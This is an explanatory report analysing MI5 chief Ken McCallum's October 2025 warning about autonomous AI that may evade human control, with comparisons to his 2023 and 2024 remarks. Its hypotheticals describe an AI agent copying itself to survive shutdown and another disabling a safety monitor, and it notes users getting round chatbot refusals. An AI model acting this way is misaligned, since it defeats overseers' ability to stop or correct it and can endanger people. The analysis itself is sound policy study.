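# MI5's October 2025 warning about autonomous AI systems that may evade human control

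## What are MI5 and its annual threat update?

MI5 is Britain's domestic security service. Its Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, gives an annual speech on threats to the country, and he gave the 2025 speech on 16 October at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. Most of it dealt with terrorists and hostile governments. Near the end of the text, which MI5 (2025) released that day, he said that the service also had to think about possible future AI systems that act on their own and may escape human control.

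All the other dangers on his list came from people: plotters, spies, hired arsonists and the officials who pay them. MI5's job is to identify and stop such people. The few sentences about AI in his long speech are worth studying because the head of MI5 was raising, in a prepared public text, a danger that might have no person behind it.

### What MI5 does

MI5 is officially called the Security Service, and its main task under the *Security Service Act 1989* is to protect national security. It works under the authority of the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and homeland security. Most of its effort goes into counter-terrorism, which means finding people who plan attacks before they carry them out, and counter-intelligence, which means detecting foreign spies and disrupting their work.

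MI5's work against foreign states has widened beyond espionage. It now uses the term "state threats", which also covers sabotage, covert interference in public life, and violence that foreign governments commission on British soil. McCallum reported in October 2025 that the number of people under investigation for such activity had risen by 35% in a year, and that his teams had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots over the same period. The terrorist threat had not receded. MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020.

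One of McCallum's cases involved six Bulgarians, now serving a combined fifty years in prison, who carried out operations in the UK and across Europe on Russian orders. He called them proxies. The Russian services have lost hundreds of officers to expulsions from European embassies, so they recruit proxies on social media, instruct them over encrypted apps and offer them cryptocurrency. MI5 tries to catch the proxy and then trace the order back to the person who gave it, which assumes that a person did give it.

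Much of MI5's information comes from people. In his October 2024 speech, published by MI5 as *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update*, McCallum listed investigators, "agent runners", data analysts and surveillance specialists among the staff who work on terrorism. An MI5 agent is a human source who secretly passes information to the service, and an agent runner is the officer who looks after that source.

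In the same speech, McCallum acknowledged that MI5 receives hundreds of fragmentary leads each month and cannot pursue them all. He described a similar choice at the strategic level, between dealing with immediate threats and preparing for next year's. Work on AI dangers that have not yet arrived is part of that preparation, and it competes with every other future concern for MI5's attention.

MI5's *Resources and Links* page describes two other intelligence agencies that work alongside it. MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service, obtains secret information and runs operations to support British foreign policy and counter threats to UK interests worldwide. GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, does signals intelligence, the collection and analysis of communications and other electronic signals. GCHQ reports to the Foreign Secretary. Roughly, MI5 handles security at home,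 MI6 gathers intelligence abroad and GCHQ covers electronic intelligence for all three, but they run many operations together, and terrorist plots in particular can cross these boundaries.

Three smaller bodies also matter to the AI question:

- The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5 that advises businesses and other organisations on physical and personnel security, including the risk from insiders, people who already have legitimate access.
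- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helps to protect critical services from cyber attacks and manages major incidents.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models. Until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute. It is not an intelligence agency, but McCallum named it beside MI5 and GCHQ as an organisation that ought to be thinking about the problem.

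### Ken McCallum

McCallum is a career MI5 officer with more than 25 years in the service. According to MI5's *Director General* page, he grew up in Glasgow, took a mathematics degree at the city's university, and spent his first ten years at MI5 working on terrorism related to Northern Ireland. He then held senior posts in countering Islamist terrorism, and in 2012 he ran all counter-terrorism investigations in the run-up to and during the London Olympics. He became Deputy Director General in 2017 and led the service's strategic response to that year's terrorist attacks and to the attempted murder of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in 2018. He has been Director General since April 2020. The Jersey Evening Post's *Head of MI5 Ken McCallum knighted in New Year Honours* (2024) reported his knighthood, which is why "Sir" appears before his name in texts from 2025 onwards.

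Two of McCallum's earlier roles are more directly relevant to AI. He led MI5's early work on cyber security, where he built up its dealings with private companies, and after the Olympics he was seconded to the government's business department to lead on digital issues. He therefore had mathematical training and some years of experience in technology policy, but he was not an AI researcher.

He is also the only serving member of MI5 whose identity is public. A scientist at a government laboratory can publish their work, take questions and defend the result at a conference, but MI5 has no named officer who can do the same. The public therefore hears MI5's own views on subjects such as AI largely through the Director General, who by MI5's own account speaks in public "very occasionally".

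### What a threat update is

A threat update is a roughly annual speech in which MI5's Director General describes the threats facing the UK and what MI5 is doing about them. He reads a prepared text to an invited audience, and MI5 publishes the full text the same day. The audience includes journalists, who can ask questions afterwards. GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats* described the October 2025 speech as an address to security correspondents. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) drew on both the October 2026 speech and the "subsequent questions from media".

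MI5's published text covers only the speech, so McCallum's answers to any questions survive only in press reports. The spoken version can also differ slightly from the text. In 2025, both GB News and Paton Walsh of CNN quoted McCallum as saying that his teams were "currently running" near-record volumes of investigations, but MI5's text omits "currently". This difference is unimportant, but exact wording matters for the AI passage, and the published text is the version that MI5 settled on in advance.

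McCallum gave his first public address as Director General in October 2020, six months into the job. HSToday, an American homeland security news site, reported on the priorities he set out. He has given five threat updates since. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) contains the text of the first, which the service filmed at Thames House, and MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) contains the text of the second. The table gives a figure on state threats from each of the five updates because that part of MI5's work has changed most.

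| Date | Place | A figure on state threats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | Thames House | Over 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites | MI5 |
| 16 November 2022 | Thames House | At least ten potential Iranian threats to kidnap or kill people in the UK since January | MI5 |
| 8 October 2024 | Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, London | 48% more state threat investigations than a year before | MI5 |
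| 16 October 2025 | Thames House | 35% more people under investigation for state threats than a year before | MI5 |
| 13 October 2026 | Thames House | More than 50 UK arrests from operations connected to Iran | Reuters |

The updates are only loosely annual. The second came sixteen months after the first, and the third almost two years after the second. There was none in 2023, and The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* called the October 2024 speech the first yearly update since 2022. McCallum did talk about AI in 2023, but in another setting, so differences between his AI remarks over time may reflect the occasion as well as a change of mind. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that the latest speech, in October 2026, brought the launch of an AI Threat Assessment Centre.

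The figures in these speeches cannot be compared directly from year to year. The 48% rise reported in 2024 is in investigations and the 35% rise reported in 2025 is in individuals, so the two cannot be combined into a two-year rise. The totals for late-stage terrorist plots are counted from different dates. The 2022 total was 37 since the start of 2017, the 2024 total was 43 since March 2017, and the 2025 total was 19 since the start of 2020. Each figure is probably sound on its own, but they do not form a series, and MI5 does not publish the records an outsider would need to build one.

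McCallum said in 2021 that he wanted to share what he could without endangering the public, and in 2025 he told his audience that he could not list the most recent disruptions. Listeners can check some of what he says against criminal trials, such as that of the six Bulgarians, but they have only MI5's word for much of the rest. A threat update has no footnotes and seldom indicates how confident the service is in its judgements.

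The update also has purposes besides informing the public. In 2021, McCallum said one reason for it was recruitment, because people who know more about MI5 are more likely to apply for a job there. He also used that speech to press for changes that MI5 wanted. He argued that the Official Secrets Act of 1911, then still a cornerstone of espionage law, was hugely out of date, and he asked technology companies to design their encrypted services so that MI5 could read a suspect's messages under a warrant. Parliament acted on the first point in 2023 by passing the National Security Act, which he credited in 2025 with closing longstanding weaknesses in the law. He also gave advice in the 2025 speech, mostly encouraging businesses to use the guidance that NPSA and NCSC publish.

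Readers can reasonably ask what MI5 hopes to achieve with any item in a threat update. The October 2025 passage on AI was unusual because it contained no request for new powers, new laws or more money, and no advice for listeners to act on.

### Misuse, loss of control and two related terms

In that passage McCallum talked about two kinds of danger from AI, and much of the argument about his warning depends on distinguishing them.

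Misuse is harm done by a person or state using an AI system as a tool. For example, a man planning an attack might ask a chatbot to help him study a building's entrances and the routine of its guards. The chatbot does what he wants, so the danger comes from him, and arresting him in time prevents the attack. McCallum gave several real examples of misuse, including would-be terrorists who try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and states that use it to improve their cyber attacks.

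Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Suppose a company sets an AI system to keep its website running and gives it a payment card for buying server space. The system calculates that a shutdown would interrupt its task, so it rents machines from another firm, copies itself onto them, and keeps running after staff switch off the original. Nobody at the company wanted this, no outsider ordered it, and arresting someone would not stop the copies.

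Loss of control requires both parts of that definition. If a system ignores an instruction and an engineer turns it off a minute later, it has malfunctioned, perhaps badly, but people are still in control. Loss of control begins when people try to turn the system off and fail, or when nobody notices that there is anything to turn off. It also comes in degrees, since "readily" could mean an hour's work for one technician or a month's work for several governments. Misuse can lead to loss of control, as when a criminal releases an AI system to steal money and then finds that he cannot stop it.

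The website system in the example is an autonomous AI system, or AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps, using software and accounts, with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, but an AI agent fixing a fault in a program will read the code, change it, run a test, look at the result and try again, possibly for hours, without asking anyone. Working with fewer interruptions makes the agent more useful, but it also leaves fewer moments when a person might notice a mistake. The word "agent" can be confusing here because MI5's own agents are people.

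Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people intend. The company wanted the website to stay up until it chose to take it down, but the system aimed only to keep it up. That difference is a failure of alignment, and it can be small enough to go unnoticed until someone tries to switch the system off. A badly aligned system need not lead to loss of control, because people may still be able to stop it before it does much harm. In the worst cases, a system has the wrong aims and people have no working means of stopping it.

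AI safety researchers commonly use these four terms. In October 2025, McCallum used only one of them, "autonomous AI systems".

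## What exactly did McCallum say about autonomous AI in October 2025?

McCallum said that MI5 needed to look ahead to "potential future risks" as well as today's threats. He meant "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", and he called them "non-human". He did not describe the danger any further. He also talked about how terrorists, governments and MI5 already use AI, about films, and about which organisations should be thinking ahead. He told his audience that he would choose his words carefully, so it seems fair to hold him to his exact wording.

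### Where the passage comes in the speech

The text MI5 released is about 2,750 words long. McCallum opened with the attack on a Manchester synagogue two weeks earlier and the twentieth anniversary of the London bombings of 7 July 2005. He then discussed terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and advised businesses on protecting themselves. He turned to AI only after this, saying "There is one last risk I can't ignore." He then spoke about criticism of MI5 in the courts before closing.

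The AI passage has 293 words, about 11% of the speech. It is longer than the parts on Iran (about 180 words) and China (about 250), but most of it is not about autonomous systems escaping control.

| What McCallum was talking about | Words |
|---|---|
| Introduction: technology and the "one last risk" | 28 |
| Terrorists and states using AI | 28 |
| MI5's own use of AI | 87 |
| MI5's century of human adversaries | 17 |
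| Autonomous AI systems that may evade control | 32 |
| Hype, Hollywood and his own optimism | 34 |
| Who should be thinking about the problem | 42 |
| Harm without intent | 21 |
| "We're on the case" | 4 |

In the first three rows, AI is a tool that people use. The discussion of autonomous AI starts with the line about human adversaries and takes 150 words, a little over 5% of the speech. McCallum spent more words on MI5's own use of AI than on anything else in the passage, and slightly more on reassuring his listeners than on the sentence that warned of the danger.

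The opening and closing of the speech hardly touch on AI. Near the start, McCallum named two dangers, terrorism and state threats, and said he would speak about the change in "covert threats". At the end, he said that MI5 faced more volume and variety of threat "from terrorists and state actors" than he had ever seen. His conclusion refers to AI at most indirectly, when he said that MI5 manages to anticipate "the next generation of threats and risks". MI5's *News and Speeches* page files the speech under accountability, Northern Ireland, partnerships, state threats and terrorism, though this is weak evidence because the site may have no label for AI. McCallum chose to add the AI passage to a speech about people, and he could have left it out without anyone noticing a gap.

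### From people using AI to AI acting alone

McCallum began with current misuse of AI. He said would-be terrorists "already try" to use it, which leaves open how often they succeed. He was firmer about states, which he said "exploit" AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks.

He then gave two examples of how his teams use AI. They search the images they have collected for the one with a gun in it, and they search large volumes of messages between suspects for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot. Officers would take far longer to go through this material without AI. These examples are the most concrete details in the AI passage, and both show AI doing what MI5 wants.

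McCallum turned to AI with a play on words. He said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". "Inhuman" here means cruel, and it sets up "non-human" in the next sentence, a word that would otherwise be redundant because every AI system is non-human.

The rest of McCallum's speech depends on adversaries being people. He directly warned Russia's proxies that their paymasters would abandon them when they were caught. He also wanted hostile states to "think twice" before acting against the UK. Such warnings can work on someone who wants to be paid or is afraid of prison, but not on an AI system that acts without human direction.

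McCallum used the word "adversary" only for people and wrote of AI "systems". In the same sentence he contrasted "today's threats" with "potential future risks". Security officials tend to use "threat" when somebody intends harm, while "risk" also covers floods and accidents, so he probably chose the word deliberately. The House of Lords Library dropped the distinction in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, describing the same passage as listing loss of control among MI5's potential future threats.

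"Loss of control" is the Library's term. It is a reasonable label for systems that evade oversight and control, but McCallum's verb was narrower. The Library's briefing draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that governments commissioned, to describe two ways of losing control:

- In passive loss of control, people stop supervising an AI system properly. Its decisions may be too fast or too complex to follow, or staff may trust it too much, or competition may push a company to automate more than it can oversee.
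- In active loss of control, the system itself undermines the people supervising it. Somebody may have designed it to be hard to control, or it may be misaligned.

"Evade" fits active loss of control much better. If a bank lets an AI system approve loans and its staff gradually stop checking the results, the system has not evaded anyone. McCallum may not have had the distinction in mind, and one verb in a speech is weak evidence of what MI5 thinks. Taken literally, though, the word describes a system that escapes people who are trying to monitor it. A person could still be to blame if they deliberately built the system to resist control.

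### What the hedges do

McCallum qualified his central sentence at almost every point, and each qualification has its own effect.

To "scope out" a problem is to work out what it involves before deciding whether to act. McCallum was therefore committing MI5 to finding out how big the problem might be, but he did not say that MI5 would counter it.

McCallum called the risks "future" and "potential", meaning that they lay after October 2025 and might never arise. His use of "may" also leaves open the possibility that highly autonomous systems could arrive but stay under control. A few sentences later, he hedged again when he spoke of what defending the country "might need to look like".

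Some accounts of McCallum's warnings leave out words that limit them. In a House of Lords speech that Westminster Brief published, a peer quoted him as having warned of "risks from non-human … AI systems". Without "potential future", the risk could be a present one, and without "autonomous", it could come from any kind of AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer on behalf of the Home Office, Lord Hanson (2025) credited McCallum with noting that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". "Poses" is in the present tense, and McCallum had not called the risks serious. Reuters summarised his October 2026 speech as saying that AI "presented a risk in itself", also without "potential" or "future", though that is the agency's wording.

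Two phrases in the original are less tentative. McCallum called autonomous AI "the next frontier", and people generally expect to reach a frontier. He also said that AI capabilities "continue to power ahead", without a "may" or "might". He gave this rapid progress as his only reason for thinking about the problem now, but he did not explain why more capable systems would be harder to control.

### The disclaimers and the named organisations

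After raising the risk, McCallum immediately tried to limit how people would interpret it. He mentioned "hype and scare-mongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". That presumably rules out robot armies and machines bent on exterminating humanity, but he did not say whether he had in mind a program stealing money, a power cut or something far worse. The report carried by Insurance Journal (2025) still mentioned *The Terminator*.

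He then called himself a "tech optimist", though only "on the whole". Listeners tend to take a warning more seriously from someone who likes the technology than from someone who has always disliked it. The remark also protected MI5's interests, because McCallum had just praised the AI tools his teams rely on and would not have wanted to sound opposed to them.

McCallum then said "you would expect" organisations like MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about the future. The wording is a little evasive because, taken literally, it describes what the audience expects rather than what the three organisations are doing. He said outright that work was under way only in the last words of the passage, "We're on the case". He did not say how many people were doing it or what they had produced.

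McCallum did not name MI6 here, though he had mentioned it shortly before as a partner in using AI to defend the UK. He did name AISI, whose staff test AI models, and called it "ground-breaking". That suggests he saw the problem as partly a technical one that spies could not handle alone. He did not mention the companies that build the most capable systems, although they would probably be the first to notice one misbehaving.

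### Harm without intent

McCallum's last point before "We're on the case" was that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) quotes the first phrase as "may never 'mean' to cause us harm", which has the same meaning. MI5 put "mean" in quotation marks in its text, apparently to avoid taking a position on whether an AI system can mean anything.

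McCallum's warning does not depend on AI systems having malice, and he did not say that they do, so replying that computers have no malice does not rebut it. For example, a port might give an AI agent the job of keeping its cranes working as fast as possible. If a safety monitor keeps pausing the cranes when people walk underneath, the agent might find a way to disable the monitor. Somebody could then be killed, even though the agent has no grudge against the dock workers and may not have anything that deserves to be called a wish.

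His concession leaves open why an AI system with no hostile motive would evade anyone. Researchers usually answer that it might do so to achieve some ordinary goal, as the crane agent does, because supervision gets in the way. The House of Lords Library calls the underlying fault "goal misspecification", meaning that developers set an objective that leads the system to pursue something they did not intend. McCallum offered no such explanation, which makes his warning harder to assess.

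The point about intent matters in practice because British officials normally consider intent when they judge how likely an attack is. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains how departments scored risks for the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks facing the country. For malicious risks such as terrorism, they weighed attackers' intentions against their capabilities, looking two years ahead. For non-malicious risks such as severe weather, they used data, modelling and expert analysis, looking five years ahead. An AI system that escapes control without meaning harm does not fit either method well. There may be no attacker whose intentions analysts could study, and in 2025 there was no long record of past cases, as there is for storms.

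The strongest word McCallum used about the risk was "reckless", which he applied to people who might ignore AI, not to AI itself. Whether ignoring a danger is reckless depends on how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Ignoring a small chance of catastrophe could well be reckless, even though ignoring the same chance of a trivial loss would not be. McCallum didn't say how likely the harm was or how severe it might be.

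### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a standard "probability yardstick" to say how likely something is. It assigns a range of percentages to each of seven terms. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which is responsible for standards across the government's intelligence analysts, sets it out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

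| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use the terms because most intelligence judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The fixed ranges let a minister who reads "unlikely" understand roughly what the analyst meant. They also require the analyst to decide how likely an event is. PHIA warns against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgement but do not commit the writer to one.

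An analyst also gives the judgement a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. An analyst could think an event highly likely but have low confidence in that view because the evidence is poor. PHIA (2025) adds in its standards for analysts that a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can show it to be wrong.

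The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published five months before McCallum's speech, has many judgements in this form. One gives a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if cyber defences lag behind or do not change. Readers can look up the term, which means a little under 50%, and check the outcome in 2027.

McCallum used none of the yardstick's seven terms. He used "may" and "potential", which are compatible with almost any probability. For an autonomous system to do serious harm in the way he described, such systems have to be developed, one has to evade control, and it then has to do the damage. If, hypothetically, each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 12.5% chance, which an analyst would call highly unlikely. If each step had a 90% chance, the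 total would be about 73%, which an analyst would call likely.

McCallum broke no rules by leaving out the yardstick's terms, because PHIA wrote its standards for analytical reports, not speeches. He didn't use the terms elsewhere in the speech either, so their absence from the AI passage is no sign that MI5 was unusually doubtful about AI. But when he talked about terrorists and hostile states, he gave listeners some idea of the scale by citing past events, such as the plots that MI5 and the police had disrupted and the conviction of five men for setting fire to an East London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He gave no similar examples for autonomous AI.

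The government does publish short statements of likelihood for some threats. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists five levels and briefly explains each. In May 2026 the national level was "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely. No comparable scale existed for AI systems in October 2025, and MI5 may not have had an estimate to publish. If it had none, McCallum could have said so. The House of Lords Library, by contrast, wrote that it was uncertain how likely the risk was or how much damage it might do.

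### What McCallum left out

Likelihood is only one of several things missing from the passage.

- **Severity.** McCallum said that AI could cause harm, but not whether he meant financial loss, deaths or the collapse of essential services.
- **Date.** The nearest he came to one was "in the years ahead".
- **Mechanism.** He did not say how a system might evade control. It could copy itself to other computers, deceive the people testing it, or hide its abilities until it was in use, and each of these would call for a different defence.
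- **Example.** He described no incident, experiment or imagined case. By August 2026 the NCSC was citing recent incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.
- **Lead body.** He named three organisations and did not say which would be in charge if a system did escape control.
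- **Money.** He announced no budget, staff or new unit for the work. Earlier in the same speech he had announced a new centre to deal with vulnerable young people drawn towards violence.
- **Law.** He did not ask for new powers or for rules on AI companies.

Some of these gaps have ordinary explanations. MI5 keeps much of its work secret, and 150 words leave little room for detail. McCallum had also said, when discussing China, that policy choices were "for government, informed by expert security advice", so he would not use a public speech to demand an AI law. The lack of an example or a mechanism is harder to excuse. Scientists had already published experiments on how AI systems behave under supervision, and he could have mentioned one without revealing secrets.

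### How much the words will bear

On the most cautious reading, McCallum said only that some kinds of AI might one day become hard to control, that nobody can be sure, and that sensible security organisations should give the possibility some thought. Most people would agree with that, including many who think the danger is remote.

At most, McCallum's words support the claim that he, as head of MI5, believed autonomous AI systems could escape human control and do real harm, even without hostile intent. He thought it would be reckless to ignore this and said that work on it had already started. He included all of this in a prepared speech, though he had plenty of more immediate dangers to discuss.

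McCallum did not say in the speech that MI5 had detected such a system, that it expected to detect one, or that it ranked the danger alongside terrorism or Russia.

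## What had he said about AI in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023, McCallum talked about AI mainly as a technology that hostile states might steal and terrorists and others might misuse. In his 2024 threat update, he mentioned it in one sentence, about MI5's own use of it. He did not raise the possibility of an AI system escaping human control on either occasion, though he may have discussed AI elsewhere in those two years.

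### The Stanford summit

On 17 October 2023, almost exactly two years before his speech on autonomous AI, McCallum appeared at Stanford University in California with the heads of the FBI and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security services. Their countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, and this was the five chiefs' first public appearance together. Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State, interviewed them at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at the university. The main subject was China's theft of Western technology.

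McCallum's official statement, which appears in NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, is the closest thing to an MI5 text of the event. He said that states which lead in areas like AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures", and that other states were making increasingly aggressive attempts to steal that advantage. In this statement, McCallum treated AI as valuable property and mentioned neither its misuse nor the difficulty of controlling it.

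He went a little further on stage. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023), Rice asked which technologies adversaries wanted and how they might use them. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, answered first and at length. He said that AI was already making minor offenders more capable and would soon make capable offenders more dangerous. His examples included finding and exploiting software flaws, and faking a child's voice to convince parents that their child had been kidnapped.

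McCallum was more guarded, saying there was "a limited extent to which I want to give good ideas to bad people". But he said AI would give adversaries new ideas and "new access to dangerous knowledge", and that this might happen sooner than people expected. He also gave an example of AI's benefits, which he called useful but not cutting-edge. MI5 collects thousands of hours of audio, some of it from tiny hidden microphones, and AI can translate the recordings and pick out possible clues.

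Nobody on the panel suggested that an AI system might cause harm without a person directing it. Wray mentioned "autonomy", but as one of the technologies that adversaries wanted to get. Rice had asked about adversaries, so the transcript is poor evidence of what the five men thought about loss of control.

They also gave a joint interview to the American television programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft* quotes McCallum on Chinese efforts to get information from researchers and company employees, and its *More from the "Five Eyes" intelligence chiefs' warning to 60 Minutes* quotes him on Russian spies. Neither article quotes him on AI misuse or control. He told technology companies they would be "reckless" not to think about geopolitics, and in 2025 he used the same word about ignoring the harm AI could do.

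### Safeguards and faked videos

In other remarks at the summit, McCallum said the risks from AI included "enabling terrorism" and spreading dangerous knowledge, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit*.

AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to refuse requests such as those for bomb-making instructions. Users can sometimes get round the refusal by rewording the request. Wray told the summit that the FBI had seen people use AI to "circumvent safeguards" in order to find out how to build a bomb, or to disguise their searches for that information.

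Wray was describing a different risk from the one in McCallum's 2025 warning about systems that may evade "human oversight and control", though the two remarks sound a little alike. The safeguards Wray meant are restrictions that a company puts on a model to stop its users from getting dangerous help, and the adversary is a person who defeats them. In McCallum's warning, the AI system itself might do the evading.

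The two problems are related because both depend on how reliably developers can make a model behave as they intend. If a cleverly worded request can get a model to break its rules, the developers have not made it follow them reliably. Anyone who accepted Wray's point in 2023 therefore had some reason to worry about more autonomous systems later, though not a strong one. A chatbot that gives in to a persistent user has not tried to escape anyone's control, and it may do nothing until the user types something.

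McCallum also talked about deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings, often made with AI, of people doing or saying things they never did. They were in the news because two had targeted Sir Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, during his party's conference that month. One falsely showed him berating his staff. McCallum said the technology had become much more sophisticated and could cause "confusion and dissension and chaos". He expected that various groups, not only the intelligence services of hostile states, might use it to influence public opinion.

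As a general election approached, McCallum said he did not want to make "some sort of strong prediction" that deepfakes would feature in the campaign, according to Ensor (2023), who took the remarks from the Daily Express. He added that MI5 would not be doing its job properly if it did not think the possibility through. He also warned against concentrating on one kind of threat, because an inventive adversary might choose another.

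His caution was sensible. PoliticsHome reported that Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, said after the July 2024 election that there was no evidence AI had affected the result. Researchers still worried that people were losing confidence in their ability to tell real material from fake, a harm that is slower and harder to measure than a change in votes.

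According to Ensor, McCallum also said that MI5 did not have the main role in responding to deepfakes, but that it would act if the threat came from a known hostile state. This rule is workable when a state is behind the video, but it does not help anyone decide who should deal with an AI system that no state or person is directing, and McCallum offered no replacement for it in 2025.

### What he asked companies and governments to do

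The chiefs had come to California partly to ask for help. They advised technology companies to follow five principles: understand who might want their work, secure their premises and systems, build security into their products, check their investors and suppliers, and plan for new risks as they grew. CBS News reported that the chiefs also met privately with 15 Silicon Valley executives.

McCallum stressed partnership throughout. He told the Stanford audience that MI5 wrote its guidance with businesses and universities. He said that making an ordinary start-up as hard to spy on as MI5 would be "a false victory", because it would destroy the openness that makes such companies inventive. He also cited MI5's own survey, in which 84% of the universities that had received an earlier set of its guidance had changed how they made decisions, but he did not say how large the changes were.

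This partnership was about who could get access to the technology. A company could follow all five principles, keep out every foreign spy and still develop an AI system that its own engineers could not control.

Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and McCallum also said it was "high time" for countries to discuss how to get the most from AI while managing the risks, "because both are real". The declaration that governments agreed there covered both misuse and unintended problems of control. McCallum may have had both in mind, but the specific risks he described at Stanford all involved people.

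### One sentence in October 2024

A year later, McCallum mentioned AI in only one sentence of his threat update of 8 October 2024, a prepared speech in which he could choose his own subjects. According to the text published by MI5, he said, "We use AI, lawfully and ethically, to detect threat amongst an avalanche of information." The sentence comes at the end of the part on China, next to remarks about cloud computing and technology that lets MI5 work with companies without either side sharing more data than necessary.

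techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary that the technology industry's trade association published the next day, repeats the point about MI5's use of AI and has no other AI remark to report. An association of technology companies would presumably have noticed a warning about AI if he had given one.

In the same speech, McCallum said it was "hard to overstate the centrality of the online world" to modern threats. He discussed extremist propaganda aimed at young people, encrypted messages, Russian cyber operations, and the online disinformation that contributed to disorder after the fatal attack in Southport that summer. He could have brought AI into nearly all of these subjects, and in 2025 he linked it to propaganda and cyber attacks. He also mentioned threats to election candidates but not deepfakes, although the general election had taken place only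 three months earlier.

McCallum has not explained the omission, so we can only guess at the reasons, but two are plausible. He had not given a threat update for almost two years and had a lot to cover, including the war in the Middle East, a rise in Russian sabotage and a resurgent Islamic State. Thompson (2024), in *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat*, called the update a "rare speech", and her headline was about terrorism. AI may also have seemed less urgent after an election in which deepfakes had made no obvious difference.

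He saw no need to include AI among the dangers he described to the public in October 2024, but twelve months later he called it a risk he could not ignore. His earlier silence does not show that MI5 was ignoring AI, since the agency keeps most of its work secret.

MI5 continued its public work with technology companies. Later in October 2024, the Five Eyes countries released shared guidance for technology start-ups, which the NCSC described as a British scheme that the other countries had joined. The guidance continued the work of the Stanford summit. It was mainly meant to protect start-ups from hostile states and did not cover how AI systems behave. MI5 lists no other speech by McCallum between March and December 2024.

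### Was 2025 a change?

The table separates the two kinds of danger that McCallum described in 2025, because only one of them was new.

| Year | Who acts | The harm | How certain he was | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | States, terrorists and others who steal or misuse AI | Stolen technology, access to dangerous knowledge, deepfakes | The risks "are real", but he would not predict deepfakes in the election | Companies and universities should protect their work, and governments should meet |
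| 2024 | MI5, which uses AI to find threats | None | He stated MI5's use of AI as a fact | Nothing about AI |
| 2025: misuse | Terrorists and states | Propaganda, weapons research, reconnaissance, election manipulation, cyber attacks | People are already doing or attempting it | Nothing about AI |
| 2025: autonomous AI | The AI system | Unspecified | "Potential" and "may" | MI5, GCHQ and AISI should think ahead |

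Every danger from AI that McCallum described in 2023 involved someone with a harmful aim, whether a foreign government seeking a company's designs, a terrorist trying to learn how to make a weapon, or a propagandist trying to make voters believe a lie. The autonomous systems he described in 2025 could be dangerous without any such person. This change in his public account of AI is the main reason the 2025 passage deserves attention.

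The 2023 and 2025 remarks are hard to compare because in 2023 he was answering questions at a Stanford event about Chinese spying, while in 2025 he was reading out a prepared text. If Rice had asked him in 2023 whether an AI system could escape human control, he might have said much of what he said two years later. So the record shows when he raised the subject in these public remarks, but not when he began to worry about it.

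The 2024 and 2025 speeches make a fairer comparison because both were threat updates with similar audiences and the same broad purpose, and McCallum was free to include AI in either. He gave AI one sentence in 2024, with no mention of danger, and a whole passage in 2025 that covered both misuse and autonomous systems. By October 2025 he had decided that the subject belonged in the speech, perhaps because of the rapid progress in AI that he mentioned there.

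His account of misuse had changed as well. At Stanford in 2023, he had treated it largely as a future problem, saying that AI "will give" adversaries access to dangerous knowledge. By 2025, he said that would-be terrorists were "already" trying to use AI for weapons research and that states were exploiting it to manipulate elections. The future problem he now described was autonomous AI.

This is only a weak reason to trust his judgement about autonomous AI. Many people expected criminals and hostile states to adopt AI, as they had adopted the internet and encrypted messaging. It is much harder to predict whether an AI system will act against the wishes of everyone involved, and MI5's experience of human adversaries helps less with that.

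### What stayed the same

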